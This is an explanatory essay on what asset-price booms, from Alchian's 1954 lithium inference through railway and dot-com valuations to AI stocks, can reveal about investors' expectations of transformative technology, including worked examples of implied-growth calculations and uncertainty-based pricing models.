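# Financial bubbles and market manias as evidence of what people expect from transformative technology

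## From an asset price to a belief about technology

In a financial boom in a new technology, the prices of assets tied to it, usually shares in the companies that build or use it, rise far faster than other prices. Railways had such booms in nineteenth-century Britain, electrical utilities had one in the United States in the 1920s, and internet companies and artificial intelligence have had them since. A technology is transformative if it lastingly changes the growth or structure of the whole economy. Forecasters trying to predict whether a technology will be transformative may want to count a boom as evidence, because investors have money at stake and some of them know the industry well. If investors pay very high prices for the shares, they may expect the technology to change the economy greatly, and they may have good reason to expect it.

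Economists disagree about how much anyone can learn from asset prices about what investors expect from a technology. The best case for trying comes from a small episode in the history of nuclear weapons.

### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

Around the start of 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wanted to know which metal went into the hydrogen bomb that the United States was about to test. RAND's engineers and physicists refused to tell him, so he looked up in a government yearbook which companies produced the candidate metals (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) and got their share prices from a broker. Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen much more than the others, and he correctly inferred that the metal was lithium. He circulated a memorandum at RAND, "The Stock Market Speaks", but RAND made him withdraw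 it two days later.

The memorandum is lost, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, rebuilt the study from prices printed in newspapers at the time. Lithium Corp. ended 1953 at $5.125 a share and was at $8.875 on February 26, 1954, the last trading day before Castle Bravo, the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with lithium fuel. It reached $13.125 on March 23 and finished the year at $28.75, a gain of 461% in twelve months. The three companies that produced the other metals gained 61% to 64%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 43%. For almost two weeks after the test, newspapers described the device as an ordinary atomic bomb.

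The record is somewhat less clear than Alchian's account. He remembered the stock going from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, but the printed prices show a low of $3.50 in September, and the stock did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested whether the stock moved unusually in late 1953, when Alchian said he was watching. Measured against January to July 1953, it did from mid-November to mid-December. The result is weaker if the baseline ends in June, and if most of 1954 is added to the baseline, little stands out until the end of March. Earnings could also explain the early rise. On November 30 the company reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year before, and Struby thinks it conceivable that the early buyers had advance word of the accounts. Even so, anyone comparing the four stocks in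 the spring of 1954 would have picked lithium.

The metal was easy to identify from share prices because there were only four candidates, and Lithium Corp. was small and specialised enough for the answer to change its prospects. Newhard left out DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse, whose other business would have hidden any effect. Comparing the four stocks with one another also removed most of the influence of factors that affect all shares, such as interest rates or the general mood.

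Most importantly, some people already knew the answer. The Atomic Energy Commission had agreed in June 1951 to produce lithium for possible use in a bomb, and people with inside knowledge could trade on it, since a federal court did not rule against that until 1966. Outsiders had hints too. *Popular Science* speculated about lithium in 1952, and the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new and simpler hydrogen bomb on January 28, 1954, weeks before the answer arrived.

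A technology boom has almost none of this. No insider knows whether a technology will transform the economy, because that is still in the future. Lithium buyers could pass on something that a few people had already found out, whereas buyers of railway or internet shares were making a forecast. A boom can also lift a whole sector or the whole market, which leaves fewer unaffected companies for comparison. It may take decades to find out whether the forecast was right.

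### What goes into a price

A share is a claim on future payments, mostly dividends. In the textbook account, its price is what investors expect those payments to be, marked down because money later is worth less than money now. Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, his Nobel lecture, sets out the simplest version. Written out term by term, it is

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

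where P is the price, D₁ is the payment that investors expect in a year's time, D₂ the payment they expect in two years, and so on. The letter r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. Part of it is what they could get on a safe asset, and the rest, the risk premium, compensates them for risk. The right-hand side of the equation is the asset's fundamental value.

An asset expected to make a single payment of $1,000 in twenty years is worth 1,000/1.08²⁰, or about $215, to investors who require a return of 8% a year. If the price jumps to $377, investors may have raised the payment they expect to $1,757. Or they may still expect $1,000 but accept a return of 5% a year, since 1,000/1.05²⁰ is also about $377. We can't tell from the price alone whether investors expect more from the asset or have become more patient or more willing to take risks. A change in the required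 return affects the price more when payments are further away, and most of the payments expected from a technology still under construction are far off. Anyone who works backwards from a price to implied growth, the growth in profits that would justify it, therefore has to assume a required return, or discount rate, first.

### Bubbles, manias and efficient markets

People who distrust a boom as evidence usually say it was a bubble. The word has no agreed meaning. From here on, "bubble" on its own means a price above fundamental value, which is the most useful sense. A bubble in this sense need not involve foolishness. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, a review of the AI case, describe the "rational bubble", in which part of the price rests only on the expectation of selling to someone else later, and buyers' expectations are consistent with one another.

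Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller, uses a stricter definition. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) quotes him as defining a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He doubts that anything meets this definition, and said in a 2010 interview, "I don't even know what a bubble means" (quoted in WESA, 2013). Shiller defines a bubble by how people behave. News of rising prices makes investors enthusiastic, and their enthusiasm spreads from person to person, amplifying stories that might justify the rise as it spreads. Cochrane (2013) complained that this is a theory of what causes bubbles, when Fama had asked how to recognise one in the data.

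Newspapers often use "bubble" to mean just a steep price rise followed by a crash, a pattern that can be measured. Greenwood and colleagues looked for American industries whose shares had gained more than 100% in two years, both outright and relative to the market, and counted a fall of 40% within the next two years as a crash. Of the 40 run-ups they found since 1928, 21 ended in a crash. But neither a crash nor its absence shows whether the earlier price was reasonable. A drug company's shares can collapse when a trial fails, even though the price the day before may have been a sensible bet.

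A mania is a period of widespread buying, new share issues and public excitement about one kind of asset, whether or not anyone overpaid. Histories of manias, the best known being Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), tend to emphasize credit. In these accounts, something new appears, lenders finance the rush into it, and distress follows. A mania can happen without a bubble, and distinguishing the two makes it easier to ask whether a particular mania was also a bubble.

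The case for trusting prices rests on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices incorporate all available information. Fama's early evidence was that price changes are very hard to predict. For the thirty Dow stocks between 1957 and 1962, the correlation between one day's change and the next averaged 0.03. If prices absorbed news slowly, the correlation should have been higher. Shiller replies that tests like this show only that people do not miss easy chances to get rich fast. Prices could drift away from fundamental value for years while their daily changes still looked close to random. Shiller's reply seems right for the present purpose, because a forecaster looking at a boom needs the level of prices to be informative, and the predictability of daily changes has little bearing on that.

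Testing whether the level of a price is right runs into what Fama named the joint-hypothesis problem. In Walker's interview *Eugene Fama*, Fama explains that nobody can say whether prices reflect all available information without a model of risk and return to establish what the price should be. Every test of market efficiency therefore also tests that model. Institutional Investor gives the usual example, which pairs efficient markets with a model in which the return investors expect on a share depends only on how strongly it moves with the market. The data contradict this combination, but they don't show which part is wrong, or whether both are.

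Someone testing market efficiency assumes that investors' beliefs are sound and checks the price, while a forecaster starts with the price and tries to recover the beliefs. Both need to know what return investors required. Alchian could mostly ignore this because an error of three percentage points a year in the required return on Lithium Corp. would have come to about a hundredth of a percentage point per trading day, and the stock rose 48% in the three weeks or so after the bomb test. In the twenty-year example above, the same three points made a difference of 76%.

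### Two inferences and five premises

Forecasting from a boom takes two separate inferences, first from the boom to what investors expect, and then from what they expect to what will happen. The dot-com boom, in which investors in the late 1990s bid up the shares of internet and other technology companies, shows why it is a mistake to treat these inferences as one.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the American exchange where many of those companies were listed, first closed above 1,000 in July 1995, according to Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite*. It gained 86% in 1999, according to Goldman Sachs, and peaked at 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000. It then fell for two and a half years, to 1,114.11 on October 9, 2002, a loss of 78%. Over the same period the Dow lost 27% and the broader S&P 500 lost 44%, as the Associated Press (2013) reported, so technology shares fell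 the most. The index did not close above its old peak until April 23, 2015, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015). That comparison ignores inflation, which would put the old peak at 6,908 in 2015 dollars, according to Fox Business' *By the numbers* (2015).

Wang and Chen point out that search, online retail and cloud computing became central to the economy, although many internet companies of the late 1990s had been dramatically overvalued relative to the cash they eventually earned. Someone who bought the index in March 2000 because they expected the internet to change commerce was right about the internet but waited fifteen years for the index to return to the price they paid. Someone else may have bought the same shares that day with no opinion about commerce, hoping only to sell them in April, and both purchases pushed the price up.

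For a boom to be good evidence that a technology will transform the economy, five things have to be true:

1. The price reflects the payments that investors expect, and the rise does not come from a lower discount rate or from greater uncertainty. (Uncertainty can raise a price because a small chance of gigantic profits pulls up the average, even if nobody thinks the gigantic profits likely.)
2. Buyers value what the asset will pay, rather than what the next buyer will give for it.
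3. Their expectations concern the technology. They are not just extending past returns into the future or repeating a popular story.
4. The profits of the owners track the technology's effect on the economy. A technology can enrich its users and leave little for shareholders, or enrich a few companies and leave the wider economy much as it was.
5. The expectations are well founded.

Premises 1 to 4 support the inference from the boom to a belief about transformation. The second inference depends entirely on premise 5, which can fail even when the others hold. In that case, the boom accurately reflects a mistaken belief. None of the premises has to hold perfectly for a boom to be informative. If half the buyers only want to resell, the boom still contains some information about what the other half believe, though the price alone will not show how the buyers divide.

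Even Lithium Corp. casts some doubt on premise 4. The demand was real, with the company's sales rising from $2.3 million in 1953 to $12.2 million in 1956, and within several years the Atomic Energy Commission was taking more than half of lithium production. Profits grew more slowly. In the accounts that Newhard reproduces, which run to 1959, net income peaked in 1958 at a little under four times its 1953 level, and the company had to divide it among more shares. The share price had multiplied by 5.6 in 1954 alone. Newhard thinks the rise looks reasonable in hindsight, given the size of the arms race that followed. He may be right, but Alchian only had to see which of four stocks had risen most, while a forecaster reading a technology boom has to know whether prices rose by the right amount.

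## How much future profit a share price implies

To judge whether a share price has risen by the right amount, a forecaster has to know what profits would justify it. Ordinary valuation uses a forecast of profits to estimate a price. Reverse valuation takes the current price and calculates the profits that would give investors the return they require. The forecaster can then compare those profits with what companies have achieved in the past.

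### The calculation

The calculation usually starts from the price-earnings ratio, or P/E, a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. Suppose a company earns $1 a share and pays no dividends, and its shares cost $100 each. The shares trade at 100 times earnings.

Two assumptions are necessary. One is the discount rate, say 10% a year. The other is the P/E at some later date, when the company has stopped growing unusually fast and investors treat it like any other, say 20 in ten years' time. This later ratio stands in for all the payments after year ten, which nobody could forecast one by one. The rest is arithmetic:

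1. With no dividends, shareholders get their whole return from the share price. A return of 10% a year for ten years turns $100 into 100 × 1.10¹⁰, or about $259.
2. A share that costs $259 and trades at 20 times earnings must have earnings of 259/20, or about $13.
3. Earnings therefore have to rise from $1 to $13 a share in ten years, which means growth of about 29% a year.

The general formula is

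1 + g = (1 + r) × (P/E today ÷ P/E later)^(1/T)

where g is the implied growth in earnings, r is the discount rate and T is the number of years. Here is what happens to the $100 share under other assumptions:

| Discount rate | Later P/E | Years | Earnings at the end, as a multiple of today's | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 13.0 | 29% |
| 7% | 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 26% |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 8.1 | 23% |
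| 10% | 30 | 10 | 8.6 | 24% |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 8.1 | 52% |
| 10% | 20 | 20 | 33.6 | 19% |

Over ten years of compounding, the small differences between the growth rates in the first four rows produce large differences in earnings. An investor who requires a return of 5% a year instead of 10% needs earnings to reach eight times today's level instead of thirteen, and assuming a later P/E of 30 makes nearly as much difference. Two people who agree completely about a technology can still disagree about whether the price is reasonable, because they require different returns or expect different later P/Es.

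Dividends would lower the growth required, since shareholders would get some of their return in cash. Issuing new shares would raise the total profit required, because the $13 is per share. A company that doubled its number of shares would have to earn twice as much in total.

### Size and timing

The last two rows of the table change only the number of years. The same $100 is a fair price if earnings will be eight times as high in five years, thirteen times in ten, or thirty-four times in twenty. So an investor who expects a fairly profitable technology soon and one who expects an enormously profitable technology in twenty years can agree on the price. A forecaster who knows only the price can't tell when investors think the technology will arrive.

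The formula also allows any path of earnings before the tenth year. Earnings that stay at $1 a share for nine years and jump to $13 in the tenth satisfy it as well as steady growth does. Several years of flat profits therefore don't, on their own, prove the buyers wrong, although by the end of the ninth year they would hold a $236 share in a company that still earned $1 a share.

### What internet shares required in 2000

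The dot-com boom is a hard case for this method because most internet companies were losing money, and a P/E means little for a company without earnings. In *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, Ofek and Richardson (2002) estimated hypothetical earnings for 400 internet companies, which made up 6% of the value of all listed American companies in February 2000. Those with accounts for 1999 had combined sales of $27.4 billion and a combined loss of $9.9 billion. Ofek and Richardson assumed that each part of the sector already earned the profit margin of its older counterpart, so online shops, for example, earned 1.9% of sales, as specialty retailers did. This gave a hypothetical profit of about $1.6 billion. Investors valued the companies at $943 billion, or 605 times that profit.

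To bring the P/E down from 605 to 20 in ten years while giving shareholders 16% a year, profits had to grow by 63.1% a year. Even if shareholders wanted no return at all, profits had to grow by 40.6% a year. Ofek and Richardson compared these rates with a study of American companies' ten-year growth rates between 1951 and 1998. To be in the fastest-growing 2%, a company had to increase its earnings by 31.3% a year, or by 22.6% among large companies. The internet sector as a whole had to average more than that.

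Profits that arrive later must be much larger to justify the same share price. If the fast growth could last thirty years instead of ten, 30% a year would have been enough, but yearly profits would have to reach about $4 trillion by the end of that period, compared with about $208 billion after ten years.

Most of Ofek and Richardson's assumptions favour the companies, but the one about profit margins may not, because some internet companies hoped to keep far more of each dollar of sales than older businesses ever had. Higher margins reduce the growth required, but even if the sector's margin had been five times as high, at 28% of sales, profits would still have had to grow by about 39% a year for ten years. Cutting the required return to 10% as well brings that down to 32%, which is roughly the threshold for the fastest-growing 2% of companies. Even with all these generous assumptions, the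 average internet company's profits would have had to grow as fast as those of some of the best companies of the previous half-century. Investors either expected growth like that or were paying for something other than expected profits.

Internet start-ups were an extreme case, but some of the largest and most profitable technology companies had the same problem. Four days after the Nasdaq peaked, Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, published *Big-Cap Tech Stocks* (2000) in the Wall Street Journal. Of the 33 companies worth more than $85 billion, nine traded at over 100 times earnings, among them Cisco, Oracle and Yahoo. Siegel assumed that these nine would meet analysts' five-year forecasts of earnings growth, which were already more than twice as high as for the S&P 500, and then grow as fast for another five years. He also assumed that investors wanted a return of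 15% a year from such risky shares. Under these assumptions, the average P/E of the nine would still be 88.6 after five years and in the mid-40s after ten, about twice his projection for the S&P 500.

Cisco, the largest of the nine, traded at 148 times earnings, and analysts expected its earnings to grow by 29.5% a year. By the formula above, its earnings had to grow by about 41% a year for shareholders to earn 15% a year while the P/E fell to 20 over ten years. If earnings had grown at the forecast rate for all ten years and the P/E had still fallen to 20, shareholders would have earned about 6% a year. An investor content with 6% could consistently have believed the forecast and bought the shares at that price.

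So the forecasts themselves need checking. Siegel argued that companies that are already huge almost never grow that fast. Schlumberger, an oilfield-services company, grew 35% a year during the 1970s, and Merck grew nearly 20% a year during the 1980s. Microsoft's ten-year growth rate was in the mid-40s, but it only became one of the very largest companies in 1993. According to Siegel, no large company had ever gone on to justify a P/E anywhere near 100.

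The simplest model, in which dividends grow at a single rate for ever, made British and American share prices of the late 1990s look far too high. According to *The Stock Market Crash of 2000*, the Bank of England economists Panigirtzoglou and Scammell found in 2002 that they could explain those prices with a model in which dividend growth passes through three stages. Under that model, whether the market as a whole was reasonably priced again depends on whether analysts' long-term growth forecasts were reasonable.

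Siegel wrote in the Wall Street Journal that "the excitement generated by the technology and communications revolution is fully justified," but he still thought the shares cost too much. A forecaster who took his refusal to buy as doubt about the technology would have misread him.

### A young company as an option

All these calculations produce a single growth rate, as if investors had one future in mind. *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies* (Schwartz and Moon, 2000) drops that assumption and treats a young company somewhat like an option, which is a right to buy something later at a fixed price. The holder of an option can gain a great deal but can lose only what the option cost. Similarly, shareholders lose only their stake if the company fails.

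They applied the idea to Amazon at the end of 1999. In their model, sales growth starts at 11% a quarter and drifts back towards an ordinary 1.5%, with random shocks along the way. Costs are 94% of sales plus a fixed $75 million a quarter, and the company goes bankrupt if its cash runs out. They ran 100,000 simulations of 25 years each, discounted the results and took the average.

The outcomes are lopsided. Ten years ahead, median sales are about $2.2 billion a quarter, but the mean is $3.8 billion because in the best 5% of simulations sales exceed $12.4 billion. The value of the company depends on the mean, so more uncertainty about growth makes it more valuable. When Schwartz and Moon made the growth rate 10% more volatile at the start, Amazon's value rose by 15%, from $5.5 billion to $6.3 billion, even though bankruptcies became slightly more common. (How far uncertainty of this kind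 can explain a whole boom is a separate matter, taken up in the next section.)

People sometimes cite the paper as a defence of internet share prices, and it does conclude that the value of an internet stock "may be rational" if growth is high enough. But its model valued Amazon's shares at $12.42 when they were trading at $76.125. Amazon also went bankrupt in 27.9% of the simulations, though that is compatible with a high share price. To match the market price, Schwartz and Moon had to double the initial volatility of the growth rate, which made the modelled share price almost twice as volatile as the real one and gave a range of future sales that they thought unrealistic. Alternatively, they could raise the profit margin from 6% to 30%, which Amazon had never come close to achieving.

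Ofek and Richardson responded that however many options a company has, those options must eventually produce revenue, and the revenue must grow at the rates they had calculated. This seems true of companies on average, but not of the typical company. In the $100 example, earnings of $13 could be the average of a one-in-ten chance of $130 and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing. Investors could therefore pay 100 times earnings for a company they thought would probably fail, so a forecaster should not assume that implied growth is the outcome investors think most likely.

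A few companies do produce the $130. Damodaran (2019), in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, notes that Amazon lost 90% of its value in the crash and later became worth a trillion dollars, while more than two-thirds of the online retailers listed in March 2000 failed. In hindsight Amazon's 1999 price looks cheap, but investors were paying high prices for many companies, and those companies could not all succeed as Amazon did.

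### Adding up the winners

A sector's prices can be checked against each other for this reason. In *The Big Market Delusion* (2020), Cornell and Damodaran argue that big new markets attract overconfident founders and investors, who see how large the market could be but underrate the competition. Each company's valuation may look plausible on its own, but together the valuations require more revenue than the market can provide. An individual valuation can also rest on very little analysis. In *Big Markets, Over Confidence and the Macro Delusion!* (2015), Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, describes meeting an analyst who was sure that Twitter was worth at least $60 a share because the online advertising market was "huge". The analyst knew the market was "really big" but had no figure for its size.

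Damodaran first did this calculation in 2013, in *When the pieces add up to too much*. For each company that depended on online advertising, he fixed a discount rate (10%), a future profit margin (25% for most of them) and the investment needed for each extra dollar of sales. He then raised revenue growth until the company's calculated value equalled its market value. Google, with revenue of $57 billion, needed $168 billion by 2023. Together, the companies on his list needed $319 billion from online advertising that year, more than his optimistic forecast of $303 billion for the entire market.

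Damodaran repeated the exercise in August 2015 and found a wider gap. To justify their share prices, the listed companies together needed revenue of $523 billion in 2025, including $129 billion for Facebook alone. Advertisers had spent about $545 billion across all media in 2014, of which $138 billion went online. Even assuming healthy growth in total advertising and an online share of 50%, he projected an online market of only $466 billion in 2025. The $523 billion left out private companies such as Snapchat and some of the advertising income of firms like Apple, so the true excess was larger. By November 2019 the required revenue had risen only to $573 billion, and that was for 2029 rather than 2025. He took this as a sign that investors were beginning to respect the limits of the market.

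These gaps depend on the assumptions used to calculate them. The 2013 gap was only 5%, and one of Damodaran's readers quickly found problems with it. LinkedIn made most of its money from recruitment, and most of Yahoo's value lay in its stakes in Alibaba and Yahoo Japan. Damodaran accepted both points, which reduce the total, but a discount rate of 12% would have raised the total above $400 billion.

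The ceiling also rose enough within two years to overturn the first conclusion. Between 2013 and 2015, news about online advertising led Damodaran to raise his optimistic forecast for the market from $303 billion in 2023 to $466 billion in 2025. A market growing steadily from $138 billion in 2014 to $466 billion in 2025 would reach about $370 billion in 2023, enough for everything that the 2013 prices required.

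Margins also matter, because a company with a higher margin needs less revenue to earn the same profit. The same reader had said that Damodaran's margin for Facebook was too low, and Damodaran doubted that it would rise. In figures he later published, Facebook's operating margin rose from 37% in 2013 to about 50% in 2017. Its revenue also more than doubled, from $17.9 billion in 2015 to $40.7 billion in 2017, although growth of about 22% a year would have been enough to keep it on course for its $129 billion. This doesn't refute the claim about the group, since Damodaran (2015) had allowed in *The Macro Delusion* that up to three companies might be undervalued because they would end up as the winners.

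Defenders of the prices can reply that investors were paying for a chance of winning and never expected every company to succeed. Suppose ten companies compete for a market that will make one of them worth $100 billion in present value and the rest worthless. If each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, each is worth $10 billion, which may look absurd next to its current sales. Nine of the ten will collapse even though investors priced all of them correctly.

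But in this example the ten prices add up to $100 billion, exactly what the market is worth. A fair chance of winning can explain why each price is high, but not a total that exceeds what the market is worth. Damodaran argues in his slides that if every entrant judged its chances fairly, the arrival of competitors would lower the value of them all. If the investors in each company were overconfident in the way he describes and put its chance at one in five, the ten prices would add up to $200 billion.

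The reply is stronger if the winner's eventual profit is also uncertain. A winner without serious rivals might earn much higher margins than the 25% Damodaran assumed for most companies, so less revenue would be needed to justify the share prices. The market may also be far larger than anyone's central forecast, and even a small chance of that raises its expected size. Investors may have thought there was a fair chance that the market would exceed even an optimistic forecast like Damodaran's $466 billion.

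When prices imply more revenue than an analyst thinks the market can hold, the companies may be overpriced, or investors may expect a bigger market than the analyst does. Damodaran had a good reason for his limit in advertising, where revenue has to come out of other companies' budgets. Today's spending is a much weaker guide to the limit for a technology that might change the whole economy, and using it as one assumes that the technology will not be transformative.

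## High prices that come from uncertainty or hedging

In Schwartz and Moon's model, Amazon became more valuable when its growth became more uncertain. Compounding alone can produce this effect. Suppose a company's profits are certain to grow by 15% a year for 15 years, compounding continuously. They end at about 9.5 times their starting level (e^(0.15 × 15)). Now suppose investors think the growth rate is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The average rate is still 15%, but profits multiply by 2.1 at the lower rate and by 42.5 at the higher one, so the average multiple is 22.3.

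A forecaster who inferred a single growth rate from the uncertain company's price would get nearly 21% a year. Investors expect 15% on average, and none of them thinks the rate will be 21%.

The effect depends on the growth rate persisting. If a new coin toss each year set growth at 5% or 25%, good and bad years would mostly cancel out, and the average multiple would be only 10.2. The effect also grows with the horizon. Compared with certain growth of 15%, a lasting rate that is equally likely to be 5% or 25% raises average profits by 13% after five years and makes them ten times as high after thirty.

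If a hundred companies each faced the gamble above independently, their combined profits would end up close to 22.3 times the starting level. Uncertainty about which internet companies would win therefore doesn't explain the sector-wide prices in Ofek and Richardson's calculation. For uncertainty to explain them, investors would have had to be unsure how the sector as a whole would do.

### The Nasdaq in March 2000

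In *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, Pástor and Veronesi (2006) answer "not necessarily" and argue that investors were uncertain in this way. They mean uncertainty that all investors share. Disagreement among investors can also raise prices, but through a different mechanism.

In an earlier draft under the same title, Pástor and Veronesi (2004) consider a share that costs 50 times its next dividend, D, when investors require a return, r, of 20% a year. If dividends grow at a single rate g forever, the price is D/(r − g), so g has to be 18%. But if investors spread their beliefs about g evenly over a range with a standard deviation of four percentage points, an average of 13.06% gives the same price. That range runs from about 6% to just under 20%, the rate at which the formula would give an infinite price. About 62% of the share's value comes from a 7% chance that dividends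 grow by more than 19% a year forever.

Pástor and Veronesi's full model limits such extremes because competition eventually takes away a company's unusual profits. The model uses the market-to-book ratio, which is the market value of a company's shares divided by its book value (the shareholders' stake recorded in its accounts). A company that earns 15% on its book value and pays no dividends increases its book value by 15% a year, so uncertainty about its average profitability is also uncertainty about how fast its book value will grow. The model treats the Nasdaq as one large company that would be more profitable than companies on the older exchanges, though investors did not know by how much. In the model, competition ends this advantage after 20 years on average, and the shares are then worth no more than book value.

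On March 10, 2000, Nasdaq companies traded at 8.55 times book value. Pástor and Veronesi calculated how uncertain investors had to be for that price to be right. In one of their main cases, investors expect an advantage of three percentage points a year, and the equity premium, the extra return they require on shares in general over safe assets, is 3% a year. The results are:

| Standard deviation of beliefs about average profitability | Market-to-book ratio | Yearly volatility of returns |
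|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.87 | 24.5% |
| 3 points | 7.41 | 40.4% |
| 3.38 points | 8.55 | 46.7% |
| Actual Nasdaq | 8.55 | 41.5% in March 2000; 47.0% on average in 2000 |

They used volatility to check whether 3.38 points was reasonable. When investors are unsure about long-run growth, a little news can move the price a lot. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share with a $1 dividend, a required return of 10% and an even chance of growing at 1% or 9% forever. The share is worth $55.56. If the chance of the higher rate falls to 40%, the value drops by 16%, to $46.67. In the Nasdaq model, the amount of uncertainty that explains the price also produces roughly the volatility that investors saw.

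The match is weaker evidence than it seems because, for any given equity premium, Pástor and Veronesi could vary two numbers, the expected advantage and the uncertainty around it, to fit two facts. Their case therefore depends on whether those numbers are believable. The level of uncertainty seems possible. It implies a 1% chance that the Nasdaq would average more than 25.25% profitability over 20 years, and the drug companies of 1954 averaged 25.20% over the following 45 years.

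The three-point advantage is harder to accept. Nasdaq companies were earning about 10% on book value at the time, compared with nearly 19% for companies on the older exchanges. Analysts expected the Nasdaq companies' earnings to grow much faster, fast enough for them to overtake the others by 2005. But Pástor and Veronesi found that the companies on the Nasdaq in 1972 had earned only 1.35 points a year more than the rest up to 1999.

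The explanation also requires that investors accepted low returns. If investors expect no advantage for the Nasdaq, three percentage points of uncertainty raise the market-to-book ratio by 41% when the equity premium is 1%, but by only 8% when the premium is 8%. Uncertainty about growth affects distant profits most, and these add little to a stock's value when the discount rate is high.

To match Amazon's price of 88 times book value, Pástor and Veronesi had to assume that investors expected its profitability to be ten percentage points above that of the older companies. Even so, the median forecast put Amazon's book value 15 years later below its 1999 level. A small chance of very fast growth raised the average, as in Schwartz and Moon's model. Yahoo's price of 78 times book value required only a 1-in-152 chance that it would be as profitable over the next 12 years as Microsoft had been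 over the previous 12.

The main weakness of the argument is that Pástor and Veronesi inferred the uncertainty from share prices and then checked it against volatility, which also comes from share prices. Speculators chasing rumours could also have made prices both high and volatile. Some of the other evidence is more independent of prices. The spread of profitability among Nasdaq companies widened in the late 1990s and narrowed after 2000, and companies were going public unusually young, which left investors with short records to judge them by. This suggests that uncertainty was high, but not whether it was high enough to explain the prices. The timing also conflicts with the model, in which investors can only become more certain as they learn. With an expected advantage of two points, the uncertainty needed to match prices rose from about three points at the end of 1999 to about four at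 the end of 2001. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge the inconsistency. They claim only that irrationality is unnecessary to explain the prices, and they allow that it may have contributed.

### A crash when the technology succeeds

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) try to explain the crash as well as the boom. In their model, prices rise and then collapse even though investors are rational and the technology works.

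A new technology arrives, and nobody knows whether it will raise or lower productivity on average. Converting the whole economy is expensive and irreversible, so at first a few small companies try the technology, and everyone learns from their results. The rest of the economy adopts it only if its expected benefit passes a threshold. That threshold is higher when conversion costs more, people dislike risk more, or they are still very unsure about the technology's effect on productivity. In the main simulations, only about 2% of new technologies pass it.

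During the trial, the new companies are a tiny part of anyone's wealth. An investor who holds a little of everything loses little if they fail, and so requires no extra return for the risk that the technology disappoints. At this stage, uncertainty raises the value of the shares through compounding, as it did for the Nasdaq. After wide adoption, nobody can avoid the risk by holding other shares, because the other companies use the technology too. If the technology disappoints, the new companies' shares lose value just when everyone is poorer. Investors therefore demand a higher return for holding them, which lowers the price.

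In the mathematics, the change comes down to one term. At the moment of decision, uncertainty multiplies the new companies' market-to-book ratio by

e^(½A²σ²) if the economy does not adopt the technology, and

e^(½(1 − 2γ)A²σ²) if it does,

where σ is the standard deviation of beliefs about the technology's effect on productivity, A is roughly the number of years over which that effect compounds, and γ measures aversion to risk. In the paper's main case, γ is 4, A is about 18, and σ has fallen to about 3.5 percentage points by the time of the decision. The first factor is then about 1.2 and the second about 0.25. Take two technologies that look almost equally productive, one just above the threshold and the other just below it. Shares in the one that the economy adopts would be worth about a fifth as much as shares in the other, relative to book value.

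Prices start to adjust before the decision about wide adoption. Good news about productivity raises expected profits, but it also makes wide adoption more likely, which raises the discount rate. While adoption is still unlikely, the effect on profits is stronger and prices rise. Later the effect on the discount rate is stronger, and more good news makes prices fall. In the simulated revolutions, prices take five years on average to fall from peak to bottom. Faster adoption and greater initial uncertainty make both the boom and the crash steeper.

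Investors in the model don't expect the crash because they don't know that the technology will be adopted. Across all 50,000 simulations, including the great majority in which the technology never spreads, they earn the return they expected on average. The boom and crash appear only when someone looks back and picks out the technologies that succeeded, as historians tend to do.

If the model is right, a crash is poor evidence that a technology has failed. A high initial price is also poor evidence that it will succeed, because the new companies have higher market-to-book ratios than the old ones even in simulations where the technology is not adopted. The rise in prices is more informative because it comes from good news about productivity. For AI, Advisor Perspectives concluded that valuations will fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer.

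### Railways and the internet

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on the internet between 1992 and 2005, using the Nasdaq for the new economy and the older American exchanges for the rest. The model predicts that as the risk spreads, the new companies' shares will move more strongly with the market, a sensitivity called beta. The Nasdaq's beta rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. The model also predicts that volatility will rise everywhere, but more in the new economy. Between 1995 and 2002 it rose from 11% to 47% on the Nasdaq and from 8% to 21% on the older exchanges. Both indexes stopped falling in October 2002, and according to the model, wide adoption had become certain by then. Three-year average productivity growth then rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005.

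American railways between 1830 and 1861 provide a rougher test. Pástor and Veronesi put wide adoption around 1857, a year after the first railway bridge across the Mississippi. The beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares lost 58.3% and other shares 33.9%. Railway shares sold for 24.9 times yearly dividends in 1846 but only 6.5 times in 1857. Yet the railways were succeeding, as their track grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860.

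The railway data are sparse, though. No month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railway shares, and the estimates of beta are imprecise. There was a banking panic in 1857, although Pástor and Veronesi cite evidence that share prices began to fall some months before it. The test is also better evidence about the crash than the boom, since the price indexes for railway and other shares both drifted downwards over the period, partly because they leave out dividends. British railway shares had a much clearer boom in the 1840s.

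Both tests use technologies that everyone now knows succeeded, and both date adoption partly from the share prices the model is supposed to explain. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge this, describing their evidence as consistent with the joint claim that their model holds and that adoption happened by the dates they give. This is the joint-hypothesis problem again.

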